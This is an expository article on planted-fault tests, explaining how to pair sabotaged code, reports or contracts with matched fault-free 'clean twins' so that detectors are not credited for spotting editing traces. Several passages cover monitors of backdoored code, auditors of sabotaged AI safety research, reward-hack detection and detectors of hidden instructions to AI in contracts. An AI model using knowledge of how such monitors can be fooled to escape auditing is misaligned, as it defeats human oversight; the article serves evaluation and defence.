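# Clean twins in planted-fault tests: matching fault-free items to sabotaged ones

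## Planted faults and the traces they leave

A planted-fault test measures how well a reviewer catches errors or sabotage in finished work. The tester takes an item that seems sound, such as a computer program, a research paper or a data analysis, deliberately adds an error, called the *planted fault*, and checks whether the reviewer finds it. The reviewer, or "detector", may be a person, an AI model that judges other models' output, or an AI agent that opens files and runs code. Programmers borrowed the method around 1970 from radar surveillance, where it kept operators alert at their screens. It matters again because AI systems now review a good deal of code and research, and the people who rely on those reviews need to know how many errors get through.

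### Why testers plant faults

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary piece of work contains. If a reviewer reports four mistakes in a published paper, an expert can check those four but can't tell how many others the reviewer missed. Planting errors lets us count the misses, at least among the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) says "Each injection is its own oracle", where an oracle is a source of correct answers. Whoever planted the error already knows what the detector should report, so nobody has to annotate anything by hand.

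Software security also has few known answers. A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to other software until something crashes. If it finds no crash in a program with no known bugs, the program may be sound or the fuzzer may be weak. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) describes injected bugs as a way around this problem.

Early users of the method also wanted to estimate how many errors remained. Suppose testers plant 40 bugs in a program, and the team finds 30 of them along with 90 natural bugs. If planted and natural bugs are equally hard to find, the team has found three quarters of each kind, so the program started with about 120 natural bugs and about 30 remain. That assumption is often false. People tend to plant faults that are simple to define, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*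 (2010), and the estimates have worked for easy errors and failed for hard ones. Natural bugs can be much harder to find than planted ones. Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for a combined total of more than 80 years of processor time, and the fuzzers found hundreds of injected bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones.

False alarms are harder to count than misses, because the original item usually has faults of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and counted any finding that matched none of them as a false positive, even if it correctly reported a defect in the original item. *To Err Is Human* (2025) estimates an AI checker's misses from 90 mistakes planted in 15 papers, and its false alarms from human inspection of its flags on 60 published papers.

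### A falsified exclusion rule

In an invented example, an analyst tests whether a phone app helps people fall asleep faster. Half of the 400 volunteers get the app. Before collecting data, the analyst wrote a plan that excludes volunteers who record fewer than five nights out of fourteen. The finished report follows the plan and finds a difference of two minutes, too small to tell from noise.

A tester now falsifies the exclusion rule. The altered report drops everyone with fewer than ten recorded nights and presents that threshold as the planned one. Volunteers who didn't benefit from the app tended to stop recording early, so the stricter rule removes most of them and the difference grows to nine minutes. A detector that understands the report could catch this by comparing the rule with the plan, or by noticing that most of the excluded volunteers come from the app group and looking into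 why.

There are easier ways to flag the report, though. The tester added a sentence to justify the new threshold, which makes the methods section slightly longer. A language model wrote that sentence, and it reads more smoothly than the analyst's clipped prose. The project's version history has forty commits (saved changes) in February and then one on 19 March. According to its caption, the analysis script produced the results table on 27 February, but the file was last changed on 19 March.

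If the tester plants every fault in a lone late commit and leaves the sound reports alone, a ten-line script that looks for such a commit will separate the two groups perfectly without checking the exclusion rules. The same script is useless against an analyst who picks the bad rule at the outset and writes the whole report around it.

A late commit is some evidence of fraud, because someone who tampers with a finished report may leave one. But honest analysts also make late commits, for example to fix a typo. No honest report in the test has a late commit, so the test exaggerates how strongly one indicates fraud.

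An *insertion artifact* is a trace left by the way someone planted a fault. It reveals the label (the tester's record of whether an item is faulty or clean) without being part of the fault. In program code, Bundt and colleagues give the example of variable names that are obviously machine-generated. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, a benchmark of experiment proposals with planted flaws, warn that future models trained on their data could learn surface cues from how it was constructed instead of the methodological reasoning.

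### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors can give a suspicion score, and the tester picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The table shows invented scores for ten reports, five of them faulty.

| | Suspicion scores | Flagged at 55 or more | Flagged at 35 or more | Flagged at 0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five faulty reports | 90, 75, 60, 40, 25 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Five clean reports | 70, 50, 30, 20, 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

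*Sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that the detector flags. With the threshold at 55, it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of clean items that the detector does not flag. At the same threshold, it is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is one minus the specificity, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 35 raises sensitivity to 80% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%.

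This trade-off is familiar from medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. At one cutoff, the measure flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but also 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, a specificity of 16%. A stricter cutoff lowered sensitivity to 72% and raised specificity to 57%, so the test's accuracy can't be stated without specifying the cutoff.

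*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn clean one. The table allows 25 such pairings, and the faulty report scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes the AUROC as the average sensitivity over all false-alarm rates. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.59 for human auditors. Lowering the threshold raised hits from 51% to 82%, but it also raised false alarms from 31% to 73%.

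False alarms also matter more in practice than a test with equal numbers of faulty and clean reports suggests. Suppose 10 reports in 1,000 contain a falsified rule, and the detector runs at the threshold of 55. It flags 6 of the 10 faulty reports and 198 of the 990 clean ones, so about 3% of its flags are correct. Monaghan and colleagues note that, in general, sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable as a condition gets rarer, while the share of flags that are correct falls.

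A detector that flags every report has a sensitivity of 100%, but its flags give no information about any of them. If a test suite contains only faulty reports, this detector scores the same as a perfect one and higher than a careful one that misses a single fault.

Real detectors do get ranked in the wrong order when they are tested only on faulty items. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve language models 114 pairs of hardware-design modules, each pair consisting of a buggy module and a correct one written to the same specification. The models saw one module at a time. GPT-4.1 missed 2 of the 114 bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 4, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly better on the buggy modules alone. But it also rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2. Together, the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Outside hardware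 design, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct programs when the prompt asks them to judge the code, justify the verdict and propose a fix.

Mahmud also checked whether artificial bugs would have given the same results, using 42 designs for which both a real bug and a one-step automatic alteration were available. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. They rejected the correct module at nearly the same rate in both cases (22% and 21%). The artificial bugs therefore made the models look more sensitive than they were to real bugs, and added no information about false alarms.

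Requiring the detector to name the fault as well as flag the item helps, but a detector that lists enough complaints will sometimes include the right one. In Mahmud's audit of 1,309 correct flags, 94% named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy modules, correctly explained only 41% of them. In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. One caught 66 errors with 704 comments, and another caught 30 with 125. The number of comments can't fully explain the results, since the best system caught 71 errors with 512 comments. Litvak did not measure false positives, so how much of any system's lead came from making more comments is unknown.

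In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared eleven earlier systems and benchmarks for AI peer review and credited only one with a full test of false positives on clean papers. Papers also define these errors differently, so comparing their rates requires checking the definitions. Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, whereas a false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that get a flag. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, rejecting a correct program counts as a false *negative*, because "positive" means that the code meets its requirements.

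### Clean twins and three sources of leakage

So the test has to include clean items. Adding other analysts' untouched reports to the falsified sleep study makes the false-alarm rate measurable, but the script that looks for late commits still gets a perfect score.

A *clean twin* is a fault-free item that matches a faulty one in everything else. For the sleep study, it would be the same report with the five-night rule intact. The untouched original lacks the faulty version's late commit and added sentence, so the tester makes a *sham edit* to the original, a harmless change that leaves both versions edited. The same language model might add a sentence justifying the five-night rule, in a commit on 19 March that also saves the results table again.

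"Fault-free" is relative here, because the original sleep study may have weaknesses that nobody has noticed, and its twin will share them. Ebadian and colleagues say that the original proposal in their own pairs need not be perfect, as long as the tampered one is less sound in the respect that the edit changed.

Information about the label can leak into a test set through how the text was changed, who or what wrote each class, and which items the tester chose to carry a fault. Distinguishing these sources helps because fixing one often leaves the others in place.

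The extra sentence, the odd commit and the mismatched dates in the sleep example are all leakage from the change itself. Small edits reduce this leakage. In *Tampered ML*, the median flaw alters 2.0% of a proposal of about 1,050 words, or roughly twenty words. An automatic check is meant to reject pairs in which unnatural prose or a stray remark reveals the flawed version, and the pipeline then puts both proposals into a shared format. But only the flawed proposal contains a rewritten passage, and a sham edit to the clean proposal would address that difference directly.

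Authorship leaks the label when different people or models produce the two classes. Suppose a language model writes complete falsified reports from scratch and human analysts supply the sound ones. The tester edits nothing, so there is no suspicious commit, but the two classes differ in every paragraph, and sham edits to the human reports would hardly reduce the difference. Matching the task closely doesn't prevent this either. Most of the buggy modules in *RTLReviewBench* are failed outputs of code-writing models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, while the correct ones are the reference solutions of an existing benchmark. Mahmud's reviewers had little chance to learn that contrast because they worked from a prompt and never trained on the pairs, but a detector trained on the pairs would have more chance to learn it.

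Selection is the least visible of these routes, because it can reveal the label even if one analyst wrote every report and every report carries an edit. A falsified exclusion rule like the one in the example only fits a study that follows people over many days and has enough dropouts for the rule to matter. If the clean reports come from a general pile that includes sales ledgers and opinion polls, a detector can use the presence of dropouts to predict that a report is faulty. Selection can also happen after the planting. Suppose the tester tries to falsify 300 sleep studies, finds that the conclusion changes in only 80, and uses the originals of the other 220 as the clean class. The conclusions of those 220 may have stayed the same because the studies had larger samples, in which case a detector can score well by reading the sample size. Drawing each clean item from the same original as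 its faulty partner prevents these selection effects, provided that the tester keeps or discards the two together.

The routes can also combine. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) describes a dataset of programs with hidden backdoors in which people wrote the honest code, language models wrote the sabotaged code, and the problems that could carry a backdoor tended to have fewer tests.

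## What a matched pair can isolate, in theory

Unlike the analyst's original, the falsified sleep report contains a false exclusion rule and has been edited. A detector could be reacting to either difference. A sham edit, which changes the text without adding a fault, lets the tester measure the two reactions separately.

### Three versions of one report

The tester prepares three versions of each report: the untouched original, a sham-edited copy and a faulty copy. The detector sees one version at a time and either flags it or doesn't. If P(flag | sham) is the share of sham-edited versions that it flags, and so on for the other two, then:

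edit effect = P(flag | sham) − P(flag | untouched)

fault effect = P(flag | faulty) − P(flag | sham)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of the untouched reports, 30% of the sham-edited ones and 72% of the faulty ones (the figures are invented). A tester without sham edits would credit the detector with the full 60-point gap between the faulty and untouched reports. But 18 of those points come from the editing itself, and the fault accounts for the other 42. A detector that flagged every edited report and no untouched ones would have a gap of 100 points and a fault effect of zero.

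Measuring the fault's effect requires only the sham-edited and faulty versions. Comparing the untouched version with the sham-edited one shows how much the editing itself matters, and so how far to trust older tests that had no sham edits.

The subtraction assumes that the sham edit leaves the same traces as the faulty one. If the sham fixes a comma while the fault rewrites two paragraphs, some of the 42 points come from editing. If the sham leaves more obvious traces than the fault, 42 is probably too low. Even with a perfect sham, the subtraction only measures the effect of a fault in an *edited* report. An analyst who puts the false rule in the first draft leaves no edit, and the three versions don't directly show how often the detector would flag that report.

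The averages also don't show what happens within pairs. A fault effect of 42 points could mean that the detector flags only the faulty version in 42% of pairs and only the sham in none, or that it flags only the faulty version in 70% and only the sham in 28%. Some tests therefore report a Both-Correct Rate, the share of pairs in which the detector flags the faulty version but not the clean one.

### Minimal pairs, contrast sets and revised reviews

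Clean twins resemble several older designs from linguistics and language processing. A *minimal pair* is two items that differ in one small way that changes the correct answer. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical, but "The cats annoys Tim" is not. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67,000 such pairs for *BLiMP*, 1,000 for each of 67 contrasts in English grammar, and checked whether language models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so the sentences in each pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

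The generator sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues point out that both members of such a pair are equally implausible, so the oddness can't explain why a model prefers one of them. For the same reason, it is acceptable for a clean twin to share the original's unnoticed weaknesses.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to existing test data. Datasets have accidental regularities. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "sleeping" almost never appears when the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can do well by relying on that word. The paper proposes that experts build a *contrast set* by writing variants x′ within some small distance of a test item x, usually with a different correct answer. Because the edits are small, the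 accidental cues stay in place and now accompany both answers. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets every variant right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near that item, but a success doesn't show that the boundary is correct, because nobody can write out every nearby variant. Likewise, a detector that flags both the clean twin and the sabotaged version has failed to isolate the fault, but one that tells them apart may have used some other difference between them.

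In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each rewrite is a *counterfactual version*, which shows what an item would look like if one property were different. In the original reviews, the word "horror" predicted a negative verdict. The workers had no reason to delete it, so every negative horror review gained a positive counterpart that still contained the word.

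One neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79% of original test reviews correctly but only 56% of revised ones. After training on the originals and revisions together, it scored about 82% on original reviews and 92% on revised ones. Doubling the number of original reviews without adding revisions raised the score on revised reviews only to 60%, so the improvement did not come just from more data.

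The workers' edits left traces that allowed BERT, a language model, to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These traces revealed little about sentiment, because the workers had turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive in equal numbers. A planted-fault test normally edits in one direction only, from sound to faulty, so unless the sound reports receive sham edits, a faulty report can be identified just by detecting that it was revised.

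### Why subtle faults make traces more tempting

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers a simple model of when a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. A hidden common cause affects two features, x₁ and x₂, and only x₁ affects the label. The best linear prediction gives x₂ no weight when x₁ is measured exactly, but x₂ becomes useful when x₁ is measured with some error, because it carries indirect information about x₁.

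For a worked case, set every coefficient and every variance in the model to 1, except for the variance v of the measurement error. The weights are then:

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v)

weight on x₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

With no error, the weights on the relevant and irrelevant features are 1 and 0. With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with v = 10 they are about 0.13 and 0.43, so the irrelevant feature gets more than three times the weight of the relevant one.

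In a planted-fault test, x₁ would be the fault and x₂ the extra sentence that came with it. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and a detector is not a linear regression. But if the pattern carries over, insertion artifacts distort results most when faults are subtle, because the detector picks up the fault poorly and a trace helps it most. In the model, revision breaks the connection between x₁ and x₂, because the editor sets x₁ directly and leaves x₂ as it was.

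### Differences that all point the same way

Pairing is not enough to isolate the fault if the twins also differ in some other consistent way. Suppose every faulty report is eight words longer than its sham-edited twin. If report lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 800 words, length has an AUROC of about 0.503 over the whole collection, which is close to chance. Yet choosing the longer report in each pair identifies the faulty one every time. A tester who only checks the pooled collection would miss this. A detector that sees one report at a time can't compare twins, but it may pick up a local sign of the added length, such as a methods section with one sentence too many.

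This happened in *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), despite considerable effort to prevent it. The benchmark has 7,512 items that test whether a model that handles both images and text can choose the right caption for a picture. Some of the wrong captions add an object. For instance, "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk" becomes "A red fire hydrant and a trash can on a city sidewalk".

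Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, gave the captions to a language model without the pictures and chose whichever caption had the higher total probability. Each extra word multiplies the total by another number below one, so the method favours shorter captions. This method chose correctly for 92.0% of the items with an added object, compared with 77.2% for CLIP, a model that was also given the pictures.

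When Udandarao and colleagues corrected for length, the language model's accuracy on the same items fell to 16.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the captions still differed systematically, and reversing the model's choices would give the right answer 83.7% of the time. Scores well below 50% can therefore indicate leftover cues, as can scores above it.

Length can still reveal which version is faulty when the average lengths are equal. If the faulty version is five words longer in nine pairs and 45 words shorter in the tenth, the averages match, but picking the longer version is right nine times out of ten. Length can also reveal the fault when the faulty version is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Suppose that, in a large collection, the faulty version is one word longer in a quarter of the pairs, nine words longer in another quarter, and five words shorter in the rest.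 The average lengths are again equal, but picking the shorter version when the gap is five words, and the longer one otherwise, is always right.

The exact condition is a symmetry. Let d be the length of the faulty version minus the length of its twin, and let someone see the two versions in random order. If version A is g words longer than version B, then:

P(A is faulty | gap of g) = P(d = g) / [P(d = g) + P(d = −g)]

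This equals one half for every g only if differences of +g and −g are equally common. They must also be equally common within each recognisable kind of report. If faults lengthen psychology papers and shorten physics papers, the differences may cancel overall, but someone who knows the field can still use them.

Hsieh and colleagues enforced this kind of symmetry for two scores, plausibility and grammar. They calculated how much each score differed between the right and wrong captions, placed every item on a grid by its two differences, and matched each cell with its mirror image on the other side of zero. They then discarded items from the fuller cell of each pair until both had the same number. Warstadt and colleagues could rely more on chance, because when two of their sentences differed in word count, the extra words generally fell at random in the grammatical or the ungrammatical one.

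Pairs that are balanced on the scores a tester has measured can still be unbalanced on others. Udandarao and colleagues applied the grammar model used in SugarCrepe's filtering to the items with an added object. It picked the right caption 46.2% of the time, close to chance, but two closely related models scored 88.5% and 96.6% on the same items.

### When no single feature should predict the label

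Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a general standard for test data. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so no word should reveal the answer by itself. In a test with two equally likely labels, this means that for every feature xᵢ:

P(label | xᵢ) = 0.5

A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues would therefore want a test of understanding to include as many negative reviews that contain "amazing" as positive ones. They call tasks that meet this standard *competency problems*.

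Their model of how data come to violate the standard fits the selection of clean reports well. The tester draws items from a balanced pool, but rejects each clean item that has feature xᵢ with probability r and draws again. The share of faulty items among those with the feature becomes 1 / (2 − r). If a tester throws out one in five clean reports that mention outliers, perhaps because they look untidy, about 56% of the remaining reports that mention outliers will be faulty. Collecting more reports in the same way doesn't correct the imbalance. With 100 such reports, it is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it is about 3.5, and a detector trained on the data can use the mention of outliers as a dependable cue.

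Gardner and colleagues also worked out when small edits remove such cues. In practice, under some strong assumptions, an edit should change the label half of the time, whichever feature it touches. In a planted-fault test that starts from sound reports, the sham edits are the ones that leave the label unchanged. So there should be as many shams as faults, both overall and for each kind of change. If the faults all add sentences and the shams all delete them, equal totals don't remove the cue.

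Two earlier sets of edits illustrate this. For yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits to a typical word came with a changed answer about 43% of the time, and nearly all the single-word cues disappeared from the edited questions. For film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by using originals and revisions together, so that a word the editor left alone appears once with each label. The half-and-half rule assumes, among other things, that features are independent. Gardner and colleagues admit that human editors can't achieve this, so they offer the rule as a guideline.

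Even when no single word predicts the label, combinations of words still can. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it will then misread "not very good".

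### Where matching has to stop

Balancing pairs of words too, then triples, and so on, would eventually remove the differences a detector needs to find faults. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the output, but neither predicts it alone. If a tester also balances the combinations, by adding a copy of each example with the opposite output, nothing is left to learn. A fault is also a combination of features. Two reports that match in every combination are the same report, and a detector can't be right about both if only one is supposed to be faulty.

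The tester has to decide which differences between paired items to remove. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) proposes two quantities that help. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an item would lose its label if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an item without the label would gain it if someone added the feature. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in a contradiction scores high on necessity, since removing it usually removes the contradiction, but low on sufficiency, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

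A login program might have a planted backdoor that admits one particular username without a password. The backdoor needs a condition in the code that checks for that username. Having a condition therefore scores high on necessity, but it scores low on sufficiency because fault-free programs also contain many conditions. A late commit scores low on both, because changing its date would not make the program safer. The tester should match the commit dates. Requiring both programs to have the same number of conditions is reasonable only if the clean one can have a harmless condition of its own, such as a check for an empty username.

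The harmless condition then becomes part of what the test measures, because a detector that doesn't understand it may raise a false alarm. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of whether models wrongly assume that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. The language model RoBERTa classified 56% of the sentence pairs correctly in one set of counterexamples and 94% in another. The harder set used constructions that were rare in the model's training data, so the shared words did not cause all of RoBERTa's errors on that set.

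Sometimes no harmless counterpart is available. Hsieh and colleagues left out wrong captions that add "no" or "not", because the word alone would reveal that they were wrong. Dropping a type of fault keeps such clues out of the test, but the test then gives no information about that type.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disagrees with treating every predictive word as a defect. In his toy restaurant reviews, "pizza" goes with praise only because the reviewers happen to like pizza, whereas "delicious" goes with praise because of what it means. Both words predict the label, so it takes knowledge of the subject, not just statistics, to see that replacing "pizza" would leave the verdict unchanged and replacing "delicious" might not. This distinction seems the better guide for choosing what to match, though checking every feature is still a good way to find candidates.

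Matching twins too closely can erase the fault's own symptoms. In the sleep study, the false rule raises the app's apparent benefit from two minutes to nine. Suppose the tester notices that a simple classifier can spot the faulty reports by the size of the benefit, and insists that both twins report the same number. The tester could alter the clean data until the honest rule also gives nine minutes, but then the clean twin describes a different study, in which the app works. Or the tester could keep only falsifications that leave the result at two minutes, but those don't affect the conclusion, and a careful reviewer loses a legitimate way to catch them, which is to look into surprising results.

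Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar point about language, that imperfect cues are often the best guide in uncertain cases. At work, an auditor should take a suspiciously late commit into account. A test with matched commits measures the auditor's success rate without that cue, which may be lower than their success rate at work.

### Whether edited pairs are varied enough

The evidence is mixed on whether training on revised pairs stops models from relying on shortcuts. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that people who make minimal edits keep making the same few kinds of edit. Suppose a text says that two children are eating pizza, and the editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such pairs learns to check the verb. It may then miss the contradiction when someone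 changes "two" to "three", because the number never varied within the training pairs and so seemed irrelevant.

They first show this in a linear model with several genuine cues. If the editors change only some of the cues, and the changed ones carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by squared strength), training on the edited data can produce a worse model than training on ordinary data. They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples in which the editors had only inserted words. It scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69% on those negation edits for the same model trained on ordinary data.

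The edits also strengthened an old shortcut, because editors often created contradictions by adding "not", which made the word an even better predictor of contradiction. On examples designed to expose reliance on this shortcut, accuracy was 50% after training on revised pairs and 58% after training on ordinary data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, likewise warns that counterfactual examples may introduce new spurious correlations.

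In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues defend revision by testing which words matter. They replaced parts of film reviews with random words, trained a simple classifier on the result and tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy fell by about 29 points when they replaced the passages that people had identified as carrying the sentiment, and rose by 1.5 points when they replaced everything else. This is good evidence that people pick out features that matter beyond the original dataset, but it doesn't answer Joshi and He's complaint that editors leave other important features untouched.

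A better reply is to vary the edits. Joshi and He's own results support this, since accuracy on a different dataset improved when they added more kinds of edit while holding the number of examples at 1,400. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, freer edits, and in some settings the edited examples were better training data than hand-made minimal edits. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieved naturally occurring text to guide the edits, which also made them more diverse and improved performance on unfamiliar data. The drawback for clean twins is that a freer rewrite gives the sham edit more changes to match.

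Most of this evidence is about training, where a narrow set of edits can teach a model to ignore other faults. In a test, a narrow set of faults limits what the result covers, though it does not cause the same bias. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises Warstadt and colleagues' carefully controlled sentences on similar grounds, because their templates often produce little structural variety. If every planted fault in the sleep study is a false exclusion rule, a fault effect of 42 points does not show how well the detector would find invented volunteers.

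## Ways to build a fault-free counterpart

A tester can get a clean version of a faulty item in five ways: keep the untouched original, give the original a sham edit, plant the fault and then repair it, ask one author for both a sound and a faulty version, or use the versions from before and after a real correction. Each method matches some features of the two versions, but the remaining differences can reveal which one is faulty.

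### The untouched original

Using the original item as the counterpart takes no extra work. The original matches the faulty version in topic, data, difficulty and nearly all of the wording, but it lacks any traces that editing leaves.

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had an AI agent plant bugs in 222 working machine-learning repositories (folders of code and data), producing 6,674 faulty variants. Many of the planted lines come with a comment that justifies the change. These comments do no harm in the original test, because the solver sees only faulty repositories and has to repair them. But if someone reused the collection to test detection, with the original repositories as the clean class, a detector could identify faulty variants by looking for unusually careful justifications in the comments.

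Better instructions reduce these traces. *Tricky²* (2026) prompts a model to add exactly one bug to a program, leave comments and formatting alone, and report the character positions of the new code. These positions also show where a sham edit should go.

Some tools alter more than the tester asked for. According to *Partially Edited Audio* (2026), programs that edit speech often rebuild the whole recording, so the unchanged passages also go through the tool's encoding. The edited recording then differs from the original throughout, even if the editor replaced only one word. Similarly, a language model that returns a whole report with one changed rule may also change curly quotation marks to straight ones on every page.

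The untouched original is a good clean twin when a script plants the fault by swapping one number for another, changes no other byte and records no edit history. In most other cases, the original needs an edit too.

### A sham edit of the same size and in the same place

If planting the fault means rewriting a sentence about excluded volunteers, the sham edit should reword that sentence without changing its meaning. The same editor should make both changes, with the same instructions apart from the request for a fault. If the sham edit only corrected a spelling mistake in the introduction, a detector could still find the faulty reports by looking for a reworked methods section.

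Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, built sham edits for photographs. Their forgeries keep the person or object in a photo and change the background. Each type of forgery has a control that goes through similar processing but still shows the real scene:

- When the forger pastes the subject onto another photo, the control pastes the subject onto a resampled copy of its own photo.
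- When a generative model paints a new background, the control passes the real photo through that model's autoencoder, the component that compresses an image and reconstructs it.
- When a program adjusts the colours of the pasted subject to suit the new scene, the control runs the same program on the real photo.

One detector of AI-generated images flagged most of the real photos that had been passed through an autoencoder. If the clean class had been untouched photos, the detector's reaction to this processing would have been counted as success at finding forgeries. The clean photos match the forged ones less closely when the forgery is a small background edit. Photos with an object removed are also compared with autoencoder-processed photos, although a different program removes the object.

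Text allows a similar design. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested programs that look for hidden instructions to AI systems in legal contracts. They added hostile instructions to some copies of the contracts, and either irrelevant boilerplate of matched length or a harmless instruction addressed to a machine to others. They then measured how well each program distinguished the altered contracts from their untouched originals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On their in-house contracts, the best specialised detector scored 0.90 for hostile additions and 0.83 for harmless ones, so most of its apparent skill was a reaction to the contract having been edited at all.

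Sham edits can also give away which reports are clean. If every clean report contains a pointless rewording, a detector can learn to treat such rewordings as a sign of a clean report. It helps to vary the shams and to choose changes an author might make, such as replacing "four or fewer" with "fewer than five". Testers should also publish the number and size of the edits in each class, as *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) does for its harmless and damaging edits.

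### Planting the fault and then repairing it

Some faults are too widespread for a simple sham. A false exclusion rule, for example, might change the methods, two tables, a caption and half of the discussion. The tester can plant such a fault, copy the result, and have the same editor repair the copy. The repaired copy shows the editor's style in every place the fault affected.

The editor has to repair the faulty text without seeing the original, because otherwise they will probably restore it letter for letter, leaving the tester with the original again. The risk is that the editor misses part of the fault. In tests on code by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of 22 repositories that had one planted bug. With ten bugs in each, it fully repaired only 3 of the 22, although it restored the repositories to 92% of their original performance on average. So a repaired report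 that gives roughly the right answer may still contain part of the fault. It is safer to plant one fault per item, tell the editor where it is, and check that spot afterwards.

With this construction, the repaired copy is also edited twice and the faulty copy only once. A second, harmless edit to the faulty copy removes this difference. The repair instructions should forbid explanatory notes, because a comment such as "corrected threshold" reveals which copy is which, just as a comment excusing a planted bug would.

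### One author writing both versions

All of these edits assume that the fault was introduced late, into work that was once sound. To test for faults present from the first draft, the tester can ask one author to write both versions from scratch. The prompts should be identical except for the sentence that requests a fault. Both versions then have the same author, and neither has any edits to detect.

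Asking an author to plant a fault can still change other parts of the item. An author who has to hide an error may add a special case, choose a different layout or explain more. Debsarkar and Nahata found that a model's honest and backdoored programs differed in layout when the prompts differed. Using nearly the same prompt for both made the programs harder, but not impossible, to tell apart.

Faulty and fault-free versions often differ in length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) covers 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. Both answers in a pair share the same question and source text, but the false answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A tester could specify the same length in both prompts, or collect several drafts of each version and pair the ones closest in length.

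It also helps to ask for a clean version that resembles the fault. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes this approach for TRACE, a collection of transcripts in which coding agents cheat on their tasks. For particular kinds of cheating, honest transcripts were written in which it took some effort to see that the cheating was absent. A detector then can't score well just by recognising the situations in which cheating is possible.

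Two separately written reports differ in almost every sentence. A tester can still compare sabotaged and clean reports on average, but can't point to one changed line as the reason a detector flagged one report and passed its twin.

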